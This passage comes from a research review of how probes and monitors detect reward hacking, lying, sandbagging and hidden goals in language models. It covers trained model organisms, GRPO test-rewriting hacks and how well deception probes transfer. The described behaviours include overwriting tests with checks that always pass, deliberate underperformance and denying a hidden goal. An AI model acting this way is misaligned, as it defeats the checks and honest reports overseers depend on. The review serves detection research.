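where r_i is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

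A flaw in the grader therefore has no effect until the model exploits it. If 1 answer in 1,000 is a hack and each group has eight answers, fewer than 1 group in 100 contains a hack. Once hacks are common, nearly every group contains one, and hacking can become the dominant behaviour within a few steps. The number of hacks the model trains on thus depends on how often it hacks, so an experimenter cannot easily vary one while holding the other fixed. Some hacks never get started. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced hacking less readily than the researchers had expected.

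The rate of a behaviour can also fall and then rise again during training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on coding problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. For about 10 steps, both models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, so the number of steps alone is weak evidence of how much hacking a model has learned.

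### A planted flaw in an arithmetic checker

A small 2026 experiment gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, sums with plus and minus signs. The checker accepted the correct result, but also the result of ignoring the minus signs and adding everything up. At first the model never stumbled on this second value, so the flaw did nothing. The experimenter then printed the wrong value in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", added a worked example that copied it, and lengthened the sums to eight terms so that honest arithmetic often failed. In about five training steps, the hack rate went from 0 to 100% and the share of correct answers fell from 64% to 0. (The reward taught the model to keep copying, but the prompt had shown it how, so this hack was only partly the model's own discovery.)

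The experimenter sampled answers from the trained model, labelled each as hacking or honest, and fitted a logistic regression probe at every layer. The test answers came from prompts that were not in the probes' training data.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, average over the answer's tokens | 0.998 |
| Probe, first few tokens of the answer | 0.996 |
| Probe, last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
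| Probe fitted to shuffled labels | 0.54 |
| Size of the number in the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's own probability for its output | 0.91 |

Checking whether the answer matched the number printed in the prompt was 100% accurate. The high score on the first few tokens did not provide an early warning, because the whole answer was only a few tokens long.

The experiment doesn't show how the probe's performance changed during training, because the experimenter fitted the probe only to the trained model. A plot over training would have had few points anyway, because calculating AUROC requires both hacks and honest answers, and the model went from producing no hacks to producing almost nothing else in five steps. Honest answers were presumably scarce in the test data too, which would make the AUROC of 0.998 less precise than it looks.

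The near-chance result at the end of the prompt may be due more to the task than to the model. Every prompt contained the wrong value, so the model had the same opportunity to cheat each time. If the chance of a hack is the same for every prompt, no detector that uses only activations from the prompt can beat 0.5. In a sleeper agent, by contrast, the year in the prompt largely determines what the model will do.

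The text-only baseline was bound to perform best here because a hack was defined as an answer that took the wrong value from the prompt. When a simple rule applied to the output supplies the labels, a probe can at best match that rule. A probe is worth using when labelling requires something too slow or expensive for routine use, such as hidden tests or expert review, or when a hack must be detected before the answer is complete.

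The experimenter also tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring at least four lines of working without checking that they were right, so the model could write plausible steps and then give the wrong value. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic. Its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, and the hack rate stayed at zero apart from one brief rise to 6%. There were therefore no disguised hacks for comparing the probe with a text check. The experiment used one tiny model, one task and one random seed, so it can't show that such hacks are rare in general or that a probe would help against them.

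### Following hacks in code

Wu and Tang tracked hacking throughout training with a difference-of-means direction for "shortcut". They built it from 60 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether someone takes an illegitimate easy way out. Projecting the activations from each coding attempt onto this direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.970, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Because none of the sentences were about coding, the direction could not reflect what rewritten tests look like in labelled examples. But a text rule could also identify these hacks without error, as Wu and Tang chose test rewriting partly because it is unmistakable.

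The average shortcut score rose during training, closely following the hack rate. This does not show that hacks became easier to detect. If a share h of attempts are hacks, the average score is

h·μ_hack + (1 − h)·μ_other

where μ_hack and μ_other are the average scores of hacks and of other attempts. The total rises with h even if both averages stay exactly where they were. An AUROC for each stage of training would show whether the gap itself had changed. The score did stay flat in models that could not overwrite the tests, so ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems was not enough to raise it.

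Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on a test harness with three exploitable weaknesses. They showed every checkpoint the same solutions, so that a changing mix of solutions would not affect the comparison. They asked each checkpoint whether a solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might be exploiting them, and language-model judges scored the replies. Scores rose first on correctness, then on test acceptance, then on exploitation, all before hacking became frequent. The scores also predicted which checkpoints with little hacking would be followed by frequent hacking.

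This is better evidence of early warning than the arithmetic experiment provides, but the forecast comes from the model's written answers to questions. Beigi and colleagues call these questions "direct probes", which could be mistaken for linear probes. The researchers also built difference-of-means directions from the activations just before each reply. Those directions carried information about the judges' scores, and removing them from the activations reduced hacking.

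One of their examples shows why a probe for deliberate cheating could work better late in training. On a sorting task, the model at step 40 submitted an object that compares as equal to anything, and in its written reasoning it treated this as a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure. At step 140 it submitted the same object but wrote that this did not solve the problem. The behaviour was a hack throughout, but if the written reasoning is accurate, a probe for "knows this is wrong" would have had nothing to detect at step 40.

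The choice of label can make an even larger difference. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B and labelled attempts to cheat separately from successful cheating. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful cheating detected successes well, with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987, but their AUROCs for detecting attempts were only 0.133 to 0.650. Training on attempts raised the latter range to 0.962–0.998. In Wu and Tang's models, early attempts mostly failed and later ones succeeded. A probe trained on successes could therefore appear to improve as the model trained, only because more of the attempts were successful.

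Jiang and colleagues compared attempts only within the same problem, so their monitor couldn't score well by recognising problems where cheating is more likely. One version adds up the scores of 88 logistic regressions on averaged and last-token activations, so it is a linear probe on those activations taken together. Their best monitor also uses simple features of the finished files and two more activation scores, and reaches 0.997. On problems with editable tests, 98.2% of the cheating attempts changed the tests, so visible evidence would also reveal most of them. But labelling the attempts required hidden tests and a large language model as judge, whereas the monitor takes about 8 milliseconds. The versions that read only activations can also run while the model is still writing.

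### Different shares of reward-hacking data

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B on mixtures of ordinary instruction data and School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that game an evaluation on otherwise harmless tasks. School of Reward Hacks made up 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100% of the training data.

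Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor passes activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders, compresses the features with principal component analysis, and applies logistic regression. The classifier is linear in the compressed features, but the whole pipeline is not a linear probe on the residual stream. The monitor averages its predicted probability over tokens and layers, and flags an answer if the average is 0.5 or above. They trained it only on the 0% and 100% adapters, not on the mixtures.

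The average predicted probability rose with the share of reward-hacking data in all three model families. The rise was almost steady in Llama and Falcon, but levelled off in Qwen at the higher shares. Agreement with GPT-4o's labels for individual answers did not follow this pattern. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught.

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
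|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

Only Llama's monitor improved clearly between 5% and 100%, and Qwen's got worse. Llama's improvement is hard to interpret because F1 for hacks depends on how common they are. If a share q of the answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer gets an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.67 at q = 0.5 and 0.95 at q = 0.9. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report the hack rate at each dose, or misses and false alarms separately, so Llama's monitor may have scored higher only because Llama hacked more often.

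The average could also rise for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues point out that the classifier's training labels identify which adapter wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack. The two adapters were trained on different kinds of prompts and answers, so the classifier could have learned any difference in subject or style. A model trained on a mixture of the two would then fall between them. An adapter trained on honest answers to the reward-hacking prompts would be the right control.

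The dose also affected where in a response the signal appeared. When the models reasoned before answering, Falcon's score rose late in the reasoning at doses of 5% and 10%, but was more even at higher doses. Llama's score started high and fell, and Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that read only the first tokens would therefore measure a different effect of dose from one that read only the last.

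It isn't clear that these models discovered the reward hacks themselves. The main text describes fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, but according to the appendix, the adapters were trained with GRPO. If the models learned by imitating the examples, the hacks were deliberately trained into them, as a backdoor would be.

### Misleading answers from human feedback

The usual evidence that probes fail on behaviour nobody deliberately trained comes from an older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. The reward model was fitted either to judgments of such arguments or to general chat preferences. They also trained DeepSeek-Coder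 7B to write programs, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training barely improved correctness, but it made errors harder for them to spot.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
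|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues then tried a version of Anthropic's defection probe that replaced the difference of two activations with a trained "1-layer MLP", which could mean either logistic regression or a small nonlinear network, depending on how one counts layers. They searched over layers and training settings and kept the best result. The method worked well on the sleeper agent, where Anthropic's original had reached 99.3%, but was not much better than guessing on the RLHF model. They concluded that success on planted deception may not carry over to misleading behaviour that arises naturally.

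Besides how the behaviour arose, the two tests differ in what the probe had to detect. Anthropic's probe had to predict a switch controlled by the year in the prompt. In the RLHF test, the probe had to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which is possible only if the activations reflect whether the output is correct. When a 7-billion-parameter model writes a faulty program, its activations may contain no information about the fault.

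*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) gives a strong reason to doubt the earlier paper's evidence. In the question-answering task, the original training code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, as roughly a third of its prompts were cut short.

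Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%, when Chandna and colleagues used a newer Llama model, included the full stories and had the model reason before answering. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations or the probe. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits on the reward model's input were deliberate, since real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source.

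Those limits may be realistic, but they affect how the probe's failure should be interpreted. A model that picks a letter without the relevant part of the story doesn't know the right answer, so a probe has no such knowledge to detect. The same probe could do much better on a model that knows the truth and argues against it. The defection probe also did badly on most of the planted backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues tried, so poor scores are not limited to behaviour that a model learned for itself. A fairer comparison would use planted and self-taught errors on the same task, and include only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no incentive to mislead.

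## Models trained to lie, keep a secret or pursue a hidden goal

A probe can't detect a lie if the model never knew the truth, which may fully explain the failure in the RLHF experiment. Other researchers have trained models to know something and deny it, and some have checked that the models do know it. The models mostly learn to deny it reliably, but linear probes for these denials have scored anywhere from well below 0.5 to 1.0.

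### How a deception probe is built

The usual method for training a deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) and needs no examples of real deception. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers put the same statement of a plain fact, such as one about the blue whale, in the model's reply after two different system prompts. One prompt tells the model to play an honest person, and the other tells it to play a deceptive one. The researchers drop the last five tokens, because these reveal whether the statement is true, and then fit a logistic regression to the residual stream at the remaining tokens to predict which system prompt the model had.

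The probe therefore learns to recognise an instruction to deceive, and researchers hope that a model deceiving for its own reasons has similar activations. In early tests, which included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, AUROC was above 0.96. But the same kind of probe often flags harmless fiction and role-play.

This probe's best-known result was catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the cutoff from the scores of individual tokens even though the probe judges a reply by its average token score. With a cutoff based on averages, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in the role-playing test. The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC.

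### Is a trained liar lying?

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. If a researcher fine-tunes a model to claim that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might repeat the claim automatically, with no belief about the sky's colour. In those two cases a good lie detector should not flag the claim, and the researcher would wrongly count that as a miss.

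Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. For the password-locked models and for AuditBench, a collection of models with 14 hidden behaviours, the developers had checked only the behaviour. The evidence was better for the Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training data, so they can't have memorised it. They could still have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret. The evidence was strongest for the Gender Secret models, which assume that the user is a man (or a woman) and deny knowing the user's gender.

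The choice of base model also matters. Many model organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about its own behaviour even before fine-tuning. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours that it doesn't have, it claimed to have each one on 7 or 8 of 40 questions. Two recent Qwen models did so on at most 1 of 40. When a Llama organism denies a behaviour that it does have, the denial could therefore be a mistake rather than a lie.

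The study built 13 new model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. The seven hidden behaviours are two versions of Gender Secret, fabricating citations in answers about AI safety, getting mathematics wrong in English but not in other languages, flattering Anthropic researchers, self-promotion, and steering users away from requests that would harm animals. The researchers described each behaviour in a system prompt and, with that prompt in place, collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions, along with some ordinary trivia. After GPT-5.5 made small corrections, they fine-tuned the model on the answers with the system prompt removed.

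To check that the models believed the hidden fact, the researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning states it. A Gender Secret model, for instance, reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The training data included such reasoning, so the model might be reciting it. The researchers also set tasks where the belief matters but the prompt doesn't ask about it, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where some endings depend on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models used the trained gender in 60% of these tasks and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

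Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of verification is a little circular. To prove that the model believes something other than what it says, the experimenter needs a way to catch the lie, so the test set contains only lies that at least one method can already catch.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

The study first tested four detectors on lies that a prompt had asked for. It used 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and trivia questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. Two of the detectors use activations. One is the instruction-pair probe described above. For the other, the "did you lie?" probe, the researchers asked the model that question after its reply and read the activation at its yes or no. Both probes may be nonlinear, because the researchers chose the best classifier from difference of means, logistic regression and a two-layer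 network. The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions, and the fourth is a language model that reads the written reasoning.

On these prompted lies, all four detectors generally did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, but there were large exceptions. On Gemma 4 31B, the instruction-pair probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.95 and the "did you lie?" probe only 0.68. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The study did not repeat the comparison across model sizes with models trained to lie.

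On the trained organisms, scores fell sharply. The table gives medians, compared with prompted lying on the same base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The reader of the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected the lies based on that reasoning.

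The instruction-pair probe seems to have kept a moderate signal but had too high a cutoff to make use of it. Its AUROC of 0.75 is the same as that of the "did you lie?" probe, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.52. The balanced accuracy is low because of the cutoff, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68 with the best cutoff. Under the same assumption, a cutoff that gave 1% false alarms on the test questions would catch about 8% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

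Cooney and colleagues refitted the detectors on every organism, so the drop can't be explained by old probes no longer suiting the changed activations. To see whether the behaviour or the training was responsible, they also gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the Gender Secret instructions as a system prompt. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of only 0.68 on this prompted version, so it probably fails on this type of lie whether the lie is trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted version and about 0.83 (read from the study's chart in *Telling FIBS*) on the trained versions.

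This comparison between a prompted and a trained model is the closest the study comes to varying the amount of training, and it suggests that detection is harder after training. But the prompted model also has an instruction to deny something in its context, and the researchers fitted the probe on conversations with similar instructions. The probe's success on the prompted model could come partly from detecting the instruction, which is no longer in the trained model's context.

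The study did not vary the amount of training for any organism. The researchers used behaviour rate mainly to decide which organisms to include, and they dropped a fourteenth because it did not lie consistently enough. The translation results differ between the two base models (60% and 78%), but the detector results are averaged over both, so we cannot check whether the model with the firmer belief was easier to detect.

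### Eight hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* tested probes on the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms and got much better results. It trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts in which any lie contradicts something earlier in the same transcript. Typically, the assistant gives either a true or a false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant replies yes or no. Few of the transcripts came from the tested models.

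The linear probe fits a logistic regression at the last token in each of six layers and averages the outputs of the layers that fit the training data well enough. The researchers' preferred "axial" probe is a small transformer that takes input from many tokens and layers at once, so it isn't linear. They trained both kinds on activations from each organism.

To test a denial, they remove the model's reasoning, add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer themselves, first with "Yes." and then with "No." The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions. For a single linear probe this is

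(w·h_yes + b) − (w·h_no + b) = w·(h_yes − h_no)

so the constant cancels, and so does anything in the conversation that shifts both activations equally. A conversation about an alarming subject, for example, needn't get a high score just because of the subject.

The lies are the organism's denials of its own goal, and the honest examples are its denials of other organisms' goals. The table gives AUROCs. "Self-report" uses the model's probability of answering no to the question about truthfulness. The last column repeats the axial test right after a turn in which the organism shows its hidden behaviour.

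| Organism | Linear probe | Axial probe | Self-report | Axial, after an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Fabricated citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Underperforming in mathematics | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Gender Secret, female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
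| Gender Secret, male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The median AUROC was 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.91 for the axial one, so the axial probe's extra complexity helped very little here. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. It caught only 17% for self-promotion, even though the AUROC there was 0.90.

The researchers trained the eighth organism, Bird Labs, to steer questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. With that marking, it recommended the company in 158 of 159 test answers and denied having a hidden goal every time. With a free-tier marking, it never recommended the company and denied the goal just as firmly. This makes it an unusually good control, because the weights and the denials are the same in both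 conditions but the denial is a lie only with the enterprise marking.

The axial probe scored 0.997 in the enterprise condition and 0.745 in the free one. If it detected only lies, it should score about 0.5 in the free condition, where neither group of answers contains any. The model may represent questions about the trained goal differently whether or not the goal is active, or a trace of the goal may remain. In terms of the gap d used earlier, the scores correspond to about 3.9 and 0.9, so roughly a quarter of the separation is present without a lie. The same could be true of the other seven organisms, whose lies and honest denials also concern different subjects. A simple check would be to have the original Qwen model answer the same questions.

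Bird Labs was also trained for longer, with 2,048 steps of 16 examples each, or nearly 33,000 examples including any repeats. The other seven organisms started from about 2,000 questions each, plus trivia. The amount of training may explain Bird Labs' near-perfect score, but its goal, system prompts and training method also differed (the student model learned to match a prompted teacher's probabilities for every token). The study gives behaviour rates only for Bird Labs, so it can't show whether they are related to detection.

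The two studies together show roughly how much detection scores depend on the detector. In a comparison designed to resemble the earlier tests, with the reasoning left in and no follow-up question, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 over the seven shared behaviours. Cooney and colleagues had reported 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe, averaged over both base models. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Someone comparing a lightly trained model from one paper with a heavily trained one from another could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the amount of training.

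### The organism that underperforms in mathematics

All four kinds of probe in *Telling FIBS* did worst on the mathematics organism, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.64. Weak training is an unlikely reason, since the behaviour carried over to 94% of new questions. The Gender Secret models used their belief less often but were easier to detect, which is, if anything, the reverse of what we would expect if more frequent behaviour were simply easier to detect.

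The researchers suggest that the wording of the mathematics organism's reasoning may matter. It tends to reason that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas a Gender Secret model reasons that it knows the user's gender. A model can treat the first as a fact about its history without having any present intention. The axial probe still reached only 0.70 on the mathematics organism when the researchers left the reasoning in the transcript for comparison with the earlier study, so removing it doesn't seem to be the main problem.

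The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations from another run. It did better than the probes on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80, but it caught only 6% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. This organism gave both methods their worst results, which the researchers take as evidence that the model doesn't really believe it has the goal when simply asked. If they are right, the labels are wrong and the probe is working correctly.

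Their best evidence is in the last column of the table, where the axial probe's AUROC for the organism's denial rises from 0.63 to 0.93 if the organism has just answered a mathematics question badly. Working on mathematics could activate the model's representation of the hidden goal, much as the sleeper agent's defection feature appeared on coding questions and hardly at all on general ones. A less interesting explanation is that the denial now contradicts the wrong answer earlier in the transcript, and the probes were trained on lies that contradict earlier text. The honest examples also include an earlier answer, but without the organism's hidden behaviour. Testing a monitor that reads only the text of these transcripts would help to decide between the two explanations.

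### Asking the model instead

Self-report did as well as the probes on models trained to pursue a hidden goal, with a median AUROC of 0.91. It can work even if the models rarely confess, because "No" only has to be a little more probable after a lie than after an honest denial.

For one-word answers, this measure is itself a linear readout. A model turns its final activation h (after normalisation) into a score for each word by multiplying it with that word's output weights u. The terms that convert scores into probabilities cancel, which leaves

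log p(No) − log p(Yes) = (u_No − u_Yes)·h

Self-report therefore has the form of a linear probe on the last layer, but its direction was not fitted to examples of lying. It clearly outperformed the fitted linear probe on both Gender Secret models and the mathematics organism, and did slightly worse on three others.

It would probably be easier to defeat than a probe on a middle layer, because training a model to insist that it is honest directly changes the probabilities of these words. It also depends on the model having some access to its own behaviour, and the false confessions of Llama 3.3 70B cast doubt on whether that model does.

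Fitted probes had an advantage over self-report in the larger models on falsehoods that no experimenter planted. *Telling FIBS* tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions, which they sometimes answer falsely. In the Qwen 3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe separated the clearest falsehoods from the clearest truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.98 or more. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. Self-report had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.96 across the Qwen models.

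As an approximate behaviour rate, the study reports the share of each model's answers that a judge was at least 90% confident contained a falsehood. This share fell from 10.7% in the smallest Qwen model to under 4% in the two largest. Detection improved as the rate fell, so the falsehoods in this family don't need a high rate to be detectable, although model size changed too. The high detection scores also need some caution. The researchers left out the 81 to 92% of answers that the judge rated between the two extremes. The honest answers came from 2 questions for one model and at most 22 for any model, so a probe could score well just by identifying which question was asked.

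### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test whether lie detectors transfer from one kind of lie to another. It covers models that lie when prompted or pressured and models fine-tuned to lie, including the team's own versions of Gender Secret. Existing detectors did little better than guessing in many of its settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to find out why. They compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, on four parts of the benchmark. In the Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself. In the two harm-pressure sets, it gives a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question or claims not to know a hazardous fact. The table shows the AUROCs. The last column is for a probe fitted to half of the same dataset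 and tested on the other half.

| Test set | Logistic probe | Difference of means | Fitted to the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.44 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender Secret (fine-tuned) | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, multiple choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, claimed ignorance | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.95 |

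On the fine-tuned Gender Secret model, probes transferred from other kinds of lie scored near chance, while the fitted probe scored perfectly. The activations therefore differ between the two groups of replies in a way that the transferred probes miss. Because the fitted probe was trained on labels from the test set itself, it may have picked up subject or wording instead of dishonesty.

The scores of 0.13 and 0.14 for claimed ignorance mean that the probe consistently rates these lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Reversing its ratings would give 0.87 and 0.86. Perhaps a probe trained on honest and dishonest assistants gives high honesty ratings to good behaviour in general, including declining to help with something dangerous.

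In the multiple-choice set, even the fitted probe reached only 0.75 and 0.82, possibly because some labels are wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama 3.3 70B part of this set, its judgements differed from the original labels for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If the checker were always right, a perfect lie detector would score 0.765 against the original labels, the average of 66% and 87%. The checker does make mistakes, and these figures come from a different model's answers, but label errors at this rate would explain most of the gap between the probe's scores and a perfect score.

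Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on fabrication, omission and exaggeration, three types of lie from another dataset. They found that the type of lie in the training data substantially changed what a probe could detect, while more flexible probes helped only in some cases. Their comparison uses one fine-tuned model and varies the layer, the probe and the probe's training data, so it can't show how the strength of fine-tuning affects detection.

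The benchmark's Gender Secret models may be hard to probe partly because their trained behaviour is weak. In translation-style tests by Cooney and colleagues, a male version from Liars' Bench assumed that the user was a man in 49% of cases, against an average of 78% for the newer Qwen 3.6 models. Probes did better on the newer models, as one would expect if more firmly held beliefs are easier to detect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the probes, their training data and the base models also differed.

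### One probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that searching for a single deception probe is a mistake. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer. The prompts accounted for 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe built from "be honest" and "be deceptive" therefore performs quite differently from one built from instructions such as to conceal something or to give in to social pressure.

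The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each test set, from those aimed at particular types of deception, raised the average to 0.797. This last figure is an upper limit, because the probes were chosen from 23 pairs of prompts using the test results, and some would score best by chance. On synthetic data, where the type of deception was known in advance, the probe for that type often beat the standard one.

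The study's largest improvement was on a set of lies told under pressure, where the score rose from 0.374 with the standard probe to 0.697. Reversing the standard probe would have given 0.626, so most of the gain comes from correcting the sign. Probes fitted directly to each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A suitable linear direction therefore seems to exist for nearly every type of lie, but it is hard to find without examples of that type. The study used ordinary instruction-tuned models and did not vary their training, so it provides no amount of training or behaviour rate to compare with these scores.

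The hidden-goal results weaken the case for using many specialised probes. The linear probe in *Telling FIBS* reached a median of 0.90 after training on one general dataset, with no labelled examples of these organisms' lies. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on only about 200 simple facts, so a lack of training data could explain some of the failures they attribute to the variety of deception. In tests on agents with secret side tasks, *Telling FIBS* found that adding more transcripts improved every probe, but that drawing them from a wider range of sources made almost no difference when the number was fixed at 15,000 or more. The question remains open, though, because the general probe scored 0.76 on one version of Gender Secret and 0.90 on the other.

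Cooney and colleagues tried the targeted approach on their prompted lies, training the instruction-pair probe on the more varied data from Natarajan's team. Median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. These are the base models for the trained organisms, tested here before any training to lie. A difference of about 0.1 between organisms built on different models could therefore come from the base model and the probe's data, even if the behaviour was trained in equally strongly.

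## Probes fitted before fine-tuning and applied after it

An auditor who wants to check a fine-tuned model often has labelled data only for the original one. New labels take time to collect, and nobody can label a behaviour they haven't noticed. The auditor can instead fit a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Most of the researchers mentioned so far did not use frozen probes like this. Cooney and colleagues, for example, refitted their deception probes on every organism. However, the trait-space monitor kept its seven directions fixed throughout training.

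The original model can't supply examples of a behaviour it doesn't have, so a frozen probe has to detect something that both the original and fine-tuned models represent, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a statement is true. Frozen probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well after heavy retraining as before. Results for truth and for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) were much more mixed.

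### Rotation and shift

A frozen probe can fail after fine-tuning because the direction that separates the two classes has rotated, or because the scores have shifted across the probe's cutoff. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. Harmless prompts scatter around (−1.5, 0) and harmful ones around (1.5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe uses the first coordinate as its score and flags any prompt that scores above 0. Its AUROC is 0.983, and it classifies 93% of prompts correctly when the two kinds are equally common.

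Suppose fine-tuning adds (3, 0) to every activation, which moves the means to (1.5, 0) and (4.5, 0). A uniform shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, as the first section showed, but at its old cutoff the probe now flags 93% of harmless prompts. Its accuracy falls to 53%, barely better than chance. Moving the cutoff to 3 restores its original accuracy.

If fine-tuning instead rotates the line between the two means by an angle θ about its midpoint, the gap between the means along the probe's direction shrinks to 3 cos θ, and changing the cutoff cannot restore it.

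| Effect of fine-tuning | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy at old cutoff | Refitted probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 93% | 0.983 |
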